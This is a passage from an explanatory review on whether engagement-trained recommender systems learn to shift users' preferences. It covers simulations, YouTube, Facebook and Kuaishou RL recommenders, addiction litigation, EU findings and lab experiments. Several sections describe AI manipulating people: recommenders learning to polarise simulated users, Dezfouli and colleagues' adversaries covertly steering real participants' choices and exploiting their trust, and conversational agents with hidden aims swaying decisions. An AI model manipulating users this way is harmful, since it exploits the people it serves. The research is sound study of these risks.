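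Zhu and colleagues also measure preference shift separately, by comparing a user's ranked list of favourites before and after a series of recommendations. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues object that this work conflates manipulation with influence by counting "any significant change in preference" as manipulation. The objection is fair when somebody simply discovers a love of chess, but it is less convincing for the decoy, which exploits a known weakness in how people compare options.

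Recommendation systems can also make people's behaviour more alike, and this doesn't require a long horizon. In a 2018 simulation study by Chaney and colleagues, this homogenisation occurred when a system learned from choices that its own recommendations had shaped. Carroll and colleagues cite the study as evidence that even myopic systems can influence users in undesirable ways. But people who see the same items may click the same items without any change in taste, so increasingly similar clicks aren't enough to show that preferences have shifted.

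*Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes a different model of taste, from Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto. Knight's model assumes that exposure to a style of music or film first teaches people to appreciate it and later makes them tired of it. A system that pursues immediate engagement drops unfamiliar material before users can develop a taste for it, and keeps promoting a favourite after they have begun to tire of it. Because users can mostly choose only what the system offers, their clicks appear to confirm that the system was right.

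In Knight's simulations, a moderate amount of prediction error sometimes left users better off because it brought variety, but too much made things worse. The model is theoretical and uses no data from Netflix, Spotify or any other service. Researchers could test its prediction that short-term optimisation should narrow people's recommendations and bore them faster than human curation does.

A little noise helps in Knight's model, whereas in the earlier simulation by Jiang and colleagues it made users' interests run to extremes faster. The two studies measure different outcomes, but they also make opposite assumptions about repetition, which strengthens a taste in one model and eventually wears it out in the other. Knight recommends judging recommendations over longer periods so that new tastes have time to develop. In the simulation with tastes on a circle, however, the longer horizon gave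 the recommender a reason to shift people's tastes.

### What the assumptions decide

Each of these recommenders exploited whatever weakness its designers had built into the simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing posts polarise people, and their system learned to show them. If such posts had slightly moderated the users' views instead, showing them would have lost clicks for no benefit. The exact strategy a system learned is therefore a poor guide to what to look for on YouTube.

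Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not every real setting will have that property. They also admit that making users pick something from every feed is unrealistic. A real person who dislikes the feed can close the app, which would make it riskier to show people unwelcome material now for the sake of later clicks. Sparr's simulation does track how many users leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans list more varied content, outside influences on opinion and longer runs as missing from their own simulation.

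The simulations show that a standard algorithm trained only for engagement can learn to favor a strategy of changing people, even when nobody has described that strategy to it. This doesn't require anything like human cunning. In terms of the four questions, training can select recommendations because they change people, provided that the changes happen, last and raise engagement. The simulations assume all three conditions, so they can't show that any of them holds on a real platform.

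One way to reduce the guesswork is to learn how preferences change from records of real behaviour. Carroll and colleagues tried this inside their simulation. They generated 10,000 histories, each ten steps long, using a mixture of feeds, and trained a neural network on three quarters of them. The network estimates a user's next preferences from the items the user has received and chosen so far. Without giving it the rule for how preferences change, they trained it to produce estimates that, when put into the formula for choices, predict what the user picks next.

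The network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rule. Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders entirely on the network's imitation users and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalty still worked. The unpenalised long-horizon system scored 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 when judged by users' initial tastes, while the penalised one scored 5.48 and 5.61.

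However, the network underestimated the harm. It estimated that the unpenalised system would score 1.28 by initial tastes, when the true score was −0.08. It still ranked that system below the penalised one, so a platform relying on it would have made the right choice but underestimated how much the choice mattered.

Applying this to real logs would be harder. The method assumes that researchers know how preferences turn into clicks, and different preferences can lead to the same clicks. In the tests, getting this relationship moderately wrong did little harm, but getting it more seriously wrong gave worse results. A platform can detect part of the error when its predictions of people's choices fail. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world, not only on what they expect from a feed, so the network might need far more data, and more varied data, than it did in the tests.

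### Changes that people would welcome

Even if a platform could perfectly predict how a feed will change people, it would still have to decide which changes to avoid. If it uses people's initial preferences as the baseline, it treats every change as harm. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone may become interested in politics on their own, and a system tied to their old tastes would then serve them badly.

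A random feed allows for some change, but it isn't neutral. It reflects whatever the platform stocks, so a site full of football would tend to produce football fans. Even in the circle simulation, where the available items were spread evenly, the random feed drew users towards one of the two peaks. *To Recommend or Not* (2022) identifies the general difficulty of finding a credible world without recommenders to compare with the real one. An experiment in India has given real people random feeds, so researchers can at least observe this alternative. But knowing where a random feed takes people doesn't tell us whether they would be glad to end up there.

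Carroll and colleagues treat the baselines as changes that are probably not too bad, and describe the combined score as a way of hedging their bets. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. They think a system has to learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit if a cookery site got him to like them, but a penalty based on his initial tastes would count that change against the site.

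Ashton and Franklin distinguish several attitudes that a system would need to learn. A person with a guilty pleasure can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, but they don't necessarily want to stop enjoying it in future. Wanting one's future tastes to be different is a separate attitude, which the mushroom example illustrates. Someone may also be happy to acquire a taste by reading and experimenting but object if a company instils it without their permission. On this view, a recommender can wrong people by blocking a change they want as well as by causing one they don't.

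One advantage of relying on meta-preferences is that they tend to be steadier than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change even that. Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. They also allow for preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, but don't explain which level should prevail when two conflict.

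A further problem with asking for consent before each change is that the system would have to predict how an item will affect a person's tastes. A recommender would need the same prediction to change people for profit. In the circle simulation, the same learned model of users was used to train both the penalised system and the one that shifted their tastes to increase engagement.

People's meta-preferences are also hard to find out. Behaviour reveals little about them, since a guilty pleasure and an innocent one produce the same clicks. Ashton and Franklin note that people may report their preferences inaccurately when asked, and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. They suggest that a recommender could show a user what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and treat the inference as an anomaly if the user rejects it. But someone embarrassed about loving musicals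 might give the same answer as someone who clicked on one by mistake.

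## What companies' papers, code and documents reveal

In the simulations, recommenders learned to change users when their training rewarded later engagement and the users were easy enough to change. Some deployed systems meet the first condition. YouTube and Facebook were already using reinforcement learning when Russell's book came out in 2019, and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has since trained a recommender to bring people back to the app sooner. The engineers who described these systems measured engagement rather than tastes, so their papers are better evidence about incentives than about effects on people.

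### Recommenders trained on later engagement

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learner that proposes videos on YouTube. *SLATEQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a second YouTube system, which estimates the long-term value of each video in a *slate*, the set of videos a person sees together. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that decided whether to send or drop each Facebook notification. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes Kuaishou's learner, which is trained to minimize the time between a person's visits.

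| System | What raises its score | How far ahead it looks | What it knows about a person | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Chen and colleagues) | Activity on the videos it recommends | 4–10 hours | Viewing history, device, time | Viewing time up 0.85% |
| YouTube (Ie and colleagues) | Engagement with each slate | Later slates, with a discount | Demographics, interests, past recommendations and responses | "Significant" gain over myopic ranking |
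| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Activity and interactions, minus a penalty per notification | Long term; several weeks of data for people who run pages | Features of the person and the notification | "Significant" gain in activity |
| Kuaishou (Cai and colleagues) | Quick returns, watch time, interactions | Many visits | Age, gender, location, viewing history | App openings up 0.45%, daily users up 0.2% |

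These gains are small for any one person. Somebody who opens Kuaishou ten times a day would open it about one extra time every three weeks. Most of the figures are also weak evidence of the value of looking ahead. Chen and colleagues gave both versions in each experiment the same reward, and the 0.85 per cent gain came from a better way of learning when people see several videos at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains from Chen and colleagues' successive improvements can't be added up, because each new version became the baseline for the next.

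Ie and colleagues compared a long-horizon system with a myopic one on real YouTube users, and the long-horizon system got more engagement. They say that such a system can give up some engagement now to get more later, which is the sign of an incentivised shift. But the reasons they give are learning what a person likes and improving satisfaction, and neither requires changing the person's tastes. Their model does allow people to develop new interests from the videos they watch, so the incentive is at least possible.

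The other YouTube system's horizon of 4 to 10 hours covers an evening. That is long enough to reward the system for recommending a video that leads someone to watch several similar ones. The system could also gain overall from forming a new taste, if that took only a few videos. If the taste took weeks to form, most of the extra viewing would come after the horizon and wouldn't count.

The training method makes slow strategies even harder to learn. The system learns from records of what older recommenders showed. Chen and colleagues correct for the difference between old and new choices only at the step they are scoring, because correcting for every later step makes the estimates too erratic. A video therefore gets credit for whatever people watched next under the older recommenders. In the earlier worked example, showing B paid off only after several showings. This system would probably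 learn that only if the older recommenders had often followed one B with another. It is also one of many systems that propose videos, and a separate model ranks the proposals.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this method but corrects over several steps at once. That should make it easier to learn strategies that unfold over a session, whether or not those strategies change users.

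### Notifications and return visits

Facebook's earlier system predicted whether a person would click a notification and whether it would lead to a meaningful interaction. Gauci and colleagues wanted to capture effects that appear long afterwards or that nobody can trace to a single notification. Their system estimates a person's total future reward with and without the notification, then sends it if the difference is large enough. It therefore selects notifications that change what people do later, rather than ones for people who would have been active anyway. A separate controller kept its decisions in line with the old system's, so it probably didn't raise activity just by sending more notifications.

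Facebook's engineers also built a tool to check whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. Among other things, it checks whether some feature of the situation is "both dependent on actions and predictive of rewards". Everitt and colleagues use nearly the same chain, in which a decision affects the user and the user affects the score, to identify a possible incentive to control the user. The feature may be harmless, such as a user's number of unread notifications. But if no such chain exists, looking ahead gains nothing, and a simpler method would do.

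Kuaishou's system has the longest time horizon. Each gap between visits counts 5 per cent less than the one before, so a gap twenty visits away still has about 36 per cent of the weight of the next one. But the system has only crude control over what people see. It sets eight weights, one for each model that predicts a reaction such as a like, a comment or a long view, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. It can't directly choose a video for the way it changes people. It might learn that people come back when it favours videos likely to make them follow an account, and following an account could well create a habit.

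Cai and colleagues tested the value of planning further ahead on simulated users built from Kuaishou's data. A simple version of the system that counted only the time until the next visit brought users back after 2.001 days on average. One that also counted later gaps between visits brought them back after 1.961 days, about an hour sooner. The simulation predicts how users react, when they leave and when they return, but has no separate model of changing tastes. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that changing users' tastes would bring them back sooner.

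The paper is also relevant to zdgroff's doubt that an algorithm could detect such effects through the noise. Noise was a problem for Kuaishou, because when people return also depends on weekends, outside events and how active they already were. The engineers scaled each gap between visits by a prediction of how long it would be, trained separate systems for more and less active users, and added immediate engagement to the reward. With these and other changes, the average return time in the simulation fell to 1.892 days, a bigger improvement than the longer horizon had brought. On a platform of Kuaishou's size, they say, even a 0.01 per cent change in retention is statistically significant, so comparing large groups can reveal very small effects.

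In the live test, the new system's lead over the old one grew for about 100 days. Cai and colleagues attribute this to continued training. Users' habits might also have been changing, which would produce a similar curve. To separate the two explanations, Kuaishou could have given both groups the same recommender afterwards and checked whether one group still came back more often.

The ranking code that X published in 2026 scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get. This looks myopic next to Kuaishou's system, but Kuaishou's ranking formula has the same form. Kuaishou's long horizon comes from the process that sets the weights, which isn't visible in the formula. Long trials of rival weights can also introduce a long horizon that isn't visible in the formula, as with the outer layer of training that Krueger and colleagues studied. Outsiders therefore need to know how a company chooses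 between versions, as well as how its code ranks posts, to determine the platform's real horizon.

### When Google measured a change in its users

Google's research on search advertising measured a lasting change in people. Online companies usually test a new version of a product with an A/B test, which gives two random groups different versions and compares them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn in *Focusing on the Long-term* that the test's results may not predict what happens once everyone has the new version and has changed their behaviour in response.

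*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) summarizes research on changes in people's willingness to click on ads. It calls a decrease ads blindness and an increase ads sightedness. In *Focus on the Long-term*, a blog post about the research, glinden (2022) explains how ads blindness develops. When a search page shows more ads, revenue rises at first, but the extra ads are worse than the ones already there, so people gradually look at ads less, click on them less and come back less often.

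Suppose, using invented numbers, that a page with four ads gets 10 clicks per 100 searches and a page with three gets 9. The four-ad page looks better in a short test. But if the poor fourth ad eventually makes people click a fifth less often, that page will get 8 clicks while the three-ad page still gets 9. A long experiment can detect this, especially if both groups see the same ads at the end, because any remaining difference in clicking must then come from a change in the people. zdgroff has sketched an experiment on tastes that uses the same logic.

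Experiments on mobile ads in 2013, along with similar studies, led Google to halve the number of search ads on mobile devices. According to glinden, showing fewer ads made less money in the short term but more in the long term.

For this narrow disposition, the answer to the first three of the four questions is yes. What Google showed people changed their clicking, the change lasted, and it affected revenue. On the fourth, people rather than a learning algorithm made the choice, but partly because of how users would change. Google gave up immediate clicks for later ones, as a long-horizon recommender might. Users got fewer poor ads as a result, so an incentive to change people can work in their favour.

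The measurement favoured showing fewer bad ads because people responded to bad ads by ignoring them. If people responded to a feed they regretted by opening it more often, the same kind of measurement would favour showing them more of it. Willingness to click is also different from taste. A person who stops looking at ads may have learned that the ads on that page are seldom useful, which is closer to learning a fact than to wanting something different.

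### Compulsive use in court

Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects users' satisfaction. In a trial in Los Angeles, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman called Kaley argued that repeated use can instead be a sign of addiction. Kaley started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She and her mother accused Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok of intentionally hooking her and causing anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts.

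On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused substantial harm (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and the rest to YouTube. The damages came to $6 million, half of it punitive, after the jurors found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud (Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). The jury made no finding about Snap or TikTok, which had settled before the trial.

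This finding is about one person. Her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that social media alone had caused them, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos.

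The judge also told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, because US law generally shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The verdict therefore mostly concerns features that people at the companies built. It provides very little evidence about what a ranking algorithm learned to show her, which is the evidence needed to show an incentivised preference shift.

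The internal documents that her lawyers showed the jury have a similar limit. One Meta document reportedly described a recruitment strategy: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, children aged 11 were four times as likely to come back to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Meta therefore had figures on how often these children returned, but the document doesn't show whether they did so out of habit, because their friends were there, or because the feed had changed what they liked.

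Both companies said they would appeal or consider appealing. In June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Kaley's was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial, and its result doesn't bind the others. Duffy reported in March that the first trials of suits by school districts and state attorneys general were due later in the year. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). That case was about consumer protection and Meta's failure to protect children from sexual predators, so it adds little evidence about compulsive use.

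### The European Commission and the feed itself

European regulators have gone further than the Los Angeles court in examining recommendations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke the act. It argued that TikTok could put people into "autopilot mode" by constantly "rewarding" them with new content, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

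The European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* reports a Commission figure that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app. This is evidence of heavy use, but it can't show which feature is responsible. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

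A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case and gives the company a chance to answer it. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover only if it then confirms the breach. *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram too, citing infinite scroll and autoplay. In February it had also opened formal proceedings against the online shop Shein, partly over points and similar rewards for using the site.

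The Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations more directly in November. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports the Commission's view that the algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate". Even if the Commission is right, a recommender that simply followed each person's latest reactions could do the same harm. The finding concerns what people see, not what they come to want as a result.

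Isola (2026) argues in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that addictive design is best understood as a property of the whole service. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points at which people might stop, notifications bring them back, and algorithms select the content most likely to feel rewarding. Because users can't tell when the next good video will come, they keep scrolling, much as people keep playing a slot machine. A click predictor that is right only some of the time would create this uncertainty even if nobody intended it. It could therefore build a habit without being trained to, and without changing anyone's tastes.

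People at Facebook decided that the app would send notifications, and that the algorithm would be rewarded for users' activity and penalised for each message. The algorithm learned from these rewards and penalties whom to notify and when. An order to adapt such a system could reduce the incentive for harmful behaviour by changing the reward or shortening the period over which the algorithm maximises it. If the order only required the company to remove one harmful pattern, the algorithm could learn another.

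## Laboratory experiments on people

Company papers seldom report how recommendations affect users. In a laboratory, researchers can give randomly chosen groups different recommendations and compare what each group then says or chooses. The sessions are short and the stakes are often a few cents, so the results are better for showing that an effect is possible than for estimating its size on a platform.

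### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some recommenders show people a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five, before they watch or buy something. Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang tested whether this number changes how much people say they like the item afterwards. Their 2013 paper, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it. The third examined how finely the effect varied within each participant.

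People's ratings moved towards the number they had seen, and moved further the more the researchers shifted it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In a classic example from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People guessed lower after comparing the percentage with a low figure than after comparing it with a high one.

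*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a later review by the same team, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports an average effect of about 0.35 stars for each star added to or taken from the prediction. The team found the effect with films, television programmes, songs and jokes. Cosley and colleagues found a similar effect in 2003 when they asked people about films they had seen. Most of the later experiments in the review are the team's own, so the effect has less independent confirmation than the number of studies suggests.

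Someone who saw a film a year ago may be unsure how much they liked it and rely on the number. That explanation is less convincing for a joke they have just heard. In the 2013 experiments, the effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. People may therefore treat the number partly as information about quality, which is closer to learning a fact than to acquiring a taste.

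The effect extends to spending. In other experiments, participants heard samples of songs and named the price they would pay for each, from 0 to 99 cents. According to the review, each extra star raised that price by almost 20 per cent, although an account from the Carlson School, where Adomavicius and Curley work, gives 10 to 15 per cent. Either figure shows that recommendations change choices, which was the first of the four questions. The second remains open because, as Adomavicius and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts a day, let alone a month. The experimenters also inflated the ratings themselves, so these experiments did not involve an algorithm that had learned to do it.

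The results also apply less directly to a feed that shows no predicted ratings. When the team gave people lists of top recommendations without ratings, it found no discernible effect on their later judgements, but the bias returned when the lists displayed ratings.

### How the altered ratings get back into the data

When a company trains a recommender on ratings, it assumes that they accurately reflect what people like. Suppose someone would have given a film 3 stars, but the system predicts 4 and shows them that number. If anchoring moves their rating toward the prediction by 35% of the error, they report 3.35. The company compares this with the prediction and finds an error of 0.65 stars, when the real error was 1. It then retrains the model on the 3.35, so part of the mistake affects later predictions for this person and for others with similar histories.

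This feedback loop would fade on its own. If the system showed each rating to the next person with the same taste, their ratings would be 3.35, 3.12 and 3.04, soon returning to 3. But a seller who added a star to every prediction would keep renewing the error, and the ratings would settle about 0.54 stars too high. Cosley and colleagues warned in 2003 that the altered ratings can make a recommender less accurate while hiding its errors, and that they give people a way to manipulate it.

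*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls correcting the ratings afterwards "very problematic", probably because anchoring affects different people and items differently. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that graphical displays caused less bias than numbers, but no design removed it completely.

### Narrow samples and confident mistakes

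A recommender can also influence people through what it leaves out. Giwon Bahg, Vladimir Sloutsky and Brandon Turner (2025) tested this with 346 participants, who had to learn to identify types of crystal-like aliens. The researchers had invented the aliens, so nobody knew anything about them beforehand. Each alien had six features, such as a box that could be black or pale grey, and grey panels hid all six features at first.

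In one of the two conditions SciTechDaily describes, participants had to uncover every feature. In the other, they chose which features to uncover, while an algorithm picked the aliens they were most likely to explore. The second group looked at fewer features and kept returning to the same ones. When the researchers tested this group on new aliens, participants often chose the wrong category, and they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

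Comparing these two groups can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because only one group was free to skip features. People may well take shortcuts even when the examples are presented at random. An experiment could check this by comparing the personalised group with people who choose freely among examples that no algorithm has selected.

The experiment measured beliefs rather than tastes. The researchers give the example of someone exploring a country's films who happens to pick an action thriller, is shown more of them and concludes that this is what the country makes. That person may stop looking for its comedies without liking comedy any less. If they changed their mind as soon as they saw a good one, their preferences would not have shifted. The study is relevant to the first question because selection can affect what people choose later, but it didn't test whether the mistaken beliefs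 lasted or kept anyone using a service for longer.

### Training a system to steer people

In the experiments on ratings, the researchers decided how to influence people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, left that to a reinforcement learner. They specified what they wanted people to do, and the system had to find out how to make them do it. They call the system an *adversary*, although they also trained one to make a game fairer. Their method has four steps:

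1. Record people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions.
2. Train a neural network to imitate them. It predicts each person's next choice from what they have done, seen and received so far, and keeps a running summary of that history.
3. Let the adversary practise on the imitation. At each turn it decides what the imitation person sees or receives, and it earns points when the imitation does what the designers want. Like a long-horizon recommender, it maximises its total over the whole task.
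4. Replace the imitation with new, real people. The network now just follows their choices and passes its summary to the adversary, which decides what they get next.

In the second step, training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(the choice the person actually made)

where P is the probability that the network gave to that choice, so the network pays most for being confidently wrong.

The imitation is necessary because the adversary needs far more practice than real people could provide. In two of the tasks, Dezfouli and colleagues trained candidate adversaries for hundreds of thousands of steps. According to their supplement, the imitation network had at most ten units in any task, and three in one of them. They then tested the adversaries on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Carroll and colleagues later trained recommenders on a learned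 imitation too, but tested them on simulated users.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | People imitated | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | When each square paid | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% by chance |
| Press a key for some shapes but not others | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
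| Trust game, adversary maximises its earnings | How much it repaid | 232 | 209 | It earned significantly more than a player that repaid at random |
| Trust game, adversary equalises earnings | How much it repaid | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayment |

### The strategies it found

In the task with two squares, people earned a cent each time their choice produced a smiley face. The adversary had to make them prefer one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each, so it couldn't simply make that square pay more often.

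It got around this by controlling which rewards people found. It first placed several rewards in a row on the target square. Once a person had settled there, it put rewards on the other square, where they would go unclaimed. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards without losing the person's interest. If someone strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. With people who tended to try the other square once and come straight back, it placed a reward on that square just after they had left it.

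Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the standard algorithm that learned to polarise simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but the figure fell to 58.1 per cent against the model imitating people. The adversary trained on that model got a model imitating Q-learning to choose the target 55.2 per cent of the time. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which introduced the task, reported a similar result in simulation. Simulated choosers picked the target 64 per cent of the time when the reward schedule was designed for the right model of the chooser, and 53 per cent when it was designed for the wrong one.

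The adversary learned a different strategy when it was retrained with a different chooser, which resembles the check for intent that Carroll and colleagues suggested. By their tests, the adversary had an incentive to influence people and acted on it reliably and covertly.

In the key-pressing task, people had to press the space bar for the common shape, which made up 90 per cent of 350 trials, and not press it for the rare one. The adversary had no information about the person and could only choose the order of the shapes. It moved the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out, since bunching them together would probably have made people more careful. This caused about 23 per cent more errors than a random order.

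The trust game is the closest of the three to a recommender's situation. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. For example, if a person invested 10 units, the adversary received 30 and could return 10 to leave both players with 20.

The adversary that maximised its own earnings started with generous repayments, especially to people who had invested little. It then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Although it was not rewarded for winning trust, it learned to do so because trusting people invested more. It gave up earnings early for larger ones later, which in a recommender would be the sign of an incentivised shift.

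In these small games, then, the answer to the fourth question is yes for behaviour: training selected actions because of how they changed people's later choices. But the participants' preferences needn't have changed, since they wanted money throughout and the adversary misled them about where to find it.

### From squares on a screen to a feed

Hand-written rules can also produce this result. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry to a competition that used the same task, with two squares and 25 rewards on each side. The researchers based their rules on the idea that people like regular patterns. The rules rewarded every second click on the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, and stopped the pattern if the person tried the other side. People chose the target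 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as with the trained adversary.

Dezfouli and colleagues' method has the advantage of requiring no such idea about people, and the same procedure worked on three different tasks. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) also tested conversational agents in a trial with 233 people. Agents given only a hidden aim could sway decisions as well as agents given established psychological tactics.

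The harm to participants was slight. Under the hand-written rules, people earned about 25 cents in rewards, no more than they could have expected from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents on average, while the rest earned 24.6. With so little to lose, people may not have bothered to look for a better strategy. They might be more careful with their savings or their vote, and less careful with a feed, where a bad choice wastes a few seconds.

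Shani-Narkiss and colleagues give another reason for caution. They cite a meta-analysis of *nudges*, small changes to how a choice is presented, which found a negligible average effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Their own experiment found a far larger effect, but in it an algorithm controlled every reward. A recommender controls what people see but not how much they enjoy it, and friends, work and rival apps also compete for their attention.

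A platform also has advantages over these adversaries. It can learn from millions of people over months, whereas each adversary learned from a few hundred people who had done one short task. Errors in the imitation mattered even in a short task, where the adversary got the imitation to choose the target square 76.4 per cent of the time and real people 70 per cent. A platform could keep correcting its imitation with new data.

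An average can also hide large differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied manipulative reward schedules in the same two kinds of task, choosing between options and holding back a response. They classed 36 per cent of people as resistant, and could partly predict susceptibility from behaviour before the manipulation began. They propose auditing platforms by fitting a small network to each user's records and flagging unusual drift. Such an audit might detect changes in somebody's behaviour, but a new job or a new baby could also cause them.

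None of the three tasks tested whether the influence lasted. Dezfouli and colleagues could have invited people back a week later, made both squares pay equally often and counted which one they chose. But people who still favoured the old target would probably be acting on an outdated belief about which square pays. To test their taste, the researchers would also have to tell them that the two squares now pay equally often.

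## Experiments on live feeds: opinions and political content

Researchers have also run experiments on the feeds that people use every day. They give randomly chosen people a different feed and later compare their opinions with those of people whose feed stayed the same. Most of these experiments concern politics. Several found no effect on political attitudes, and others found small effects.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

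In 2023, X let people choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, which was the default, used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add others from accounts the person didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each of them at random to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85 per cent said they had used their assigned tab always or most of the time.

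The study combined two experiments. About a quarter of the participants (1,206) had been using the chronological feed, so comparing those who stayed on it with those who moved to the algorithmic feed shows the effect of switching the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and the same comparison among them shows the effect of switching it off.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
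|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacks a positive view of President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. Gauthier and colleagues also combined every question about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and a shift of 0.12 would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off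 moved the index by 0.02, and this estimate is precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 back in the other direction.

Neither switch changed people's attachment to a party or their *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters.

Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds. The algorithm favoured popular posts, with an average of 13,212 likes per post in the algorithmic feed against 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed to 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, and that of liberal posts only from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent.

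The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to be sure. In their feeds, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole shift. The replacement of journalists by activists may have mattered more, but the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

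### Why a follow matters

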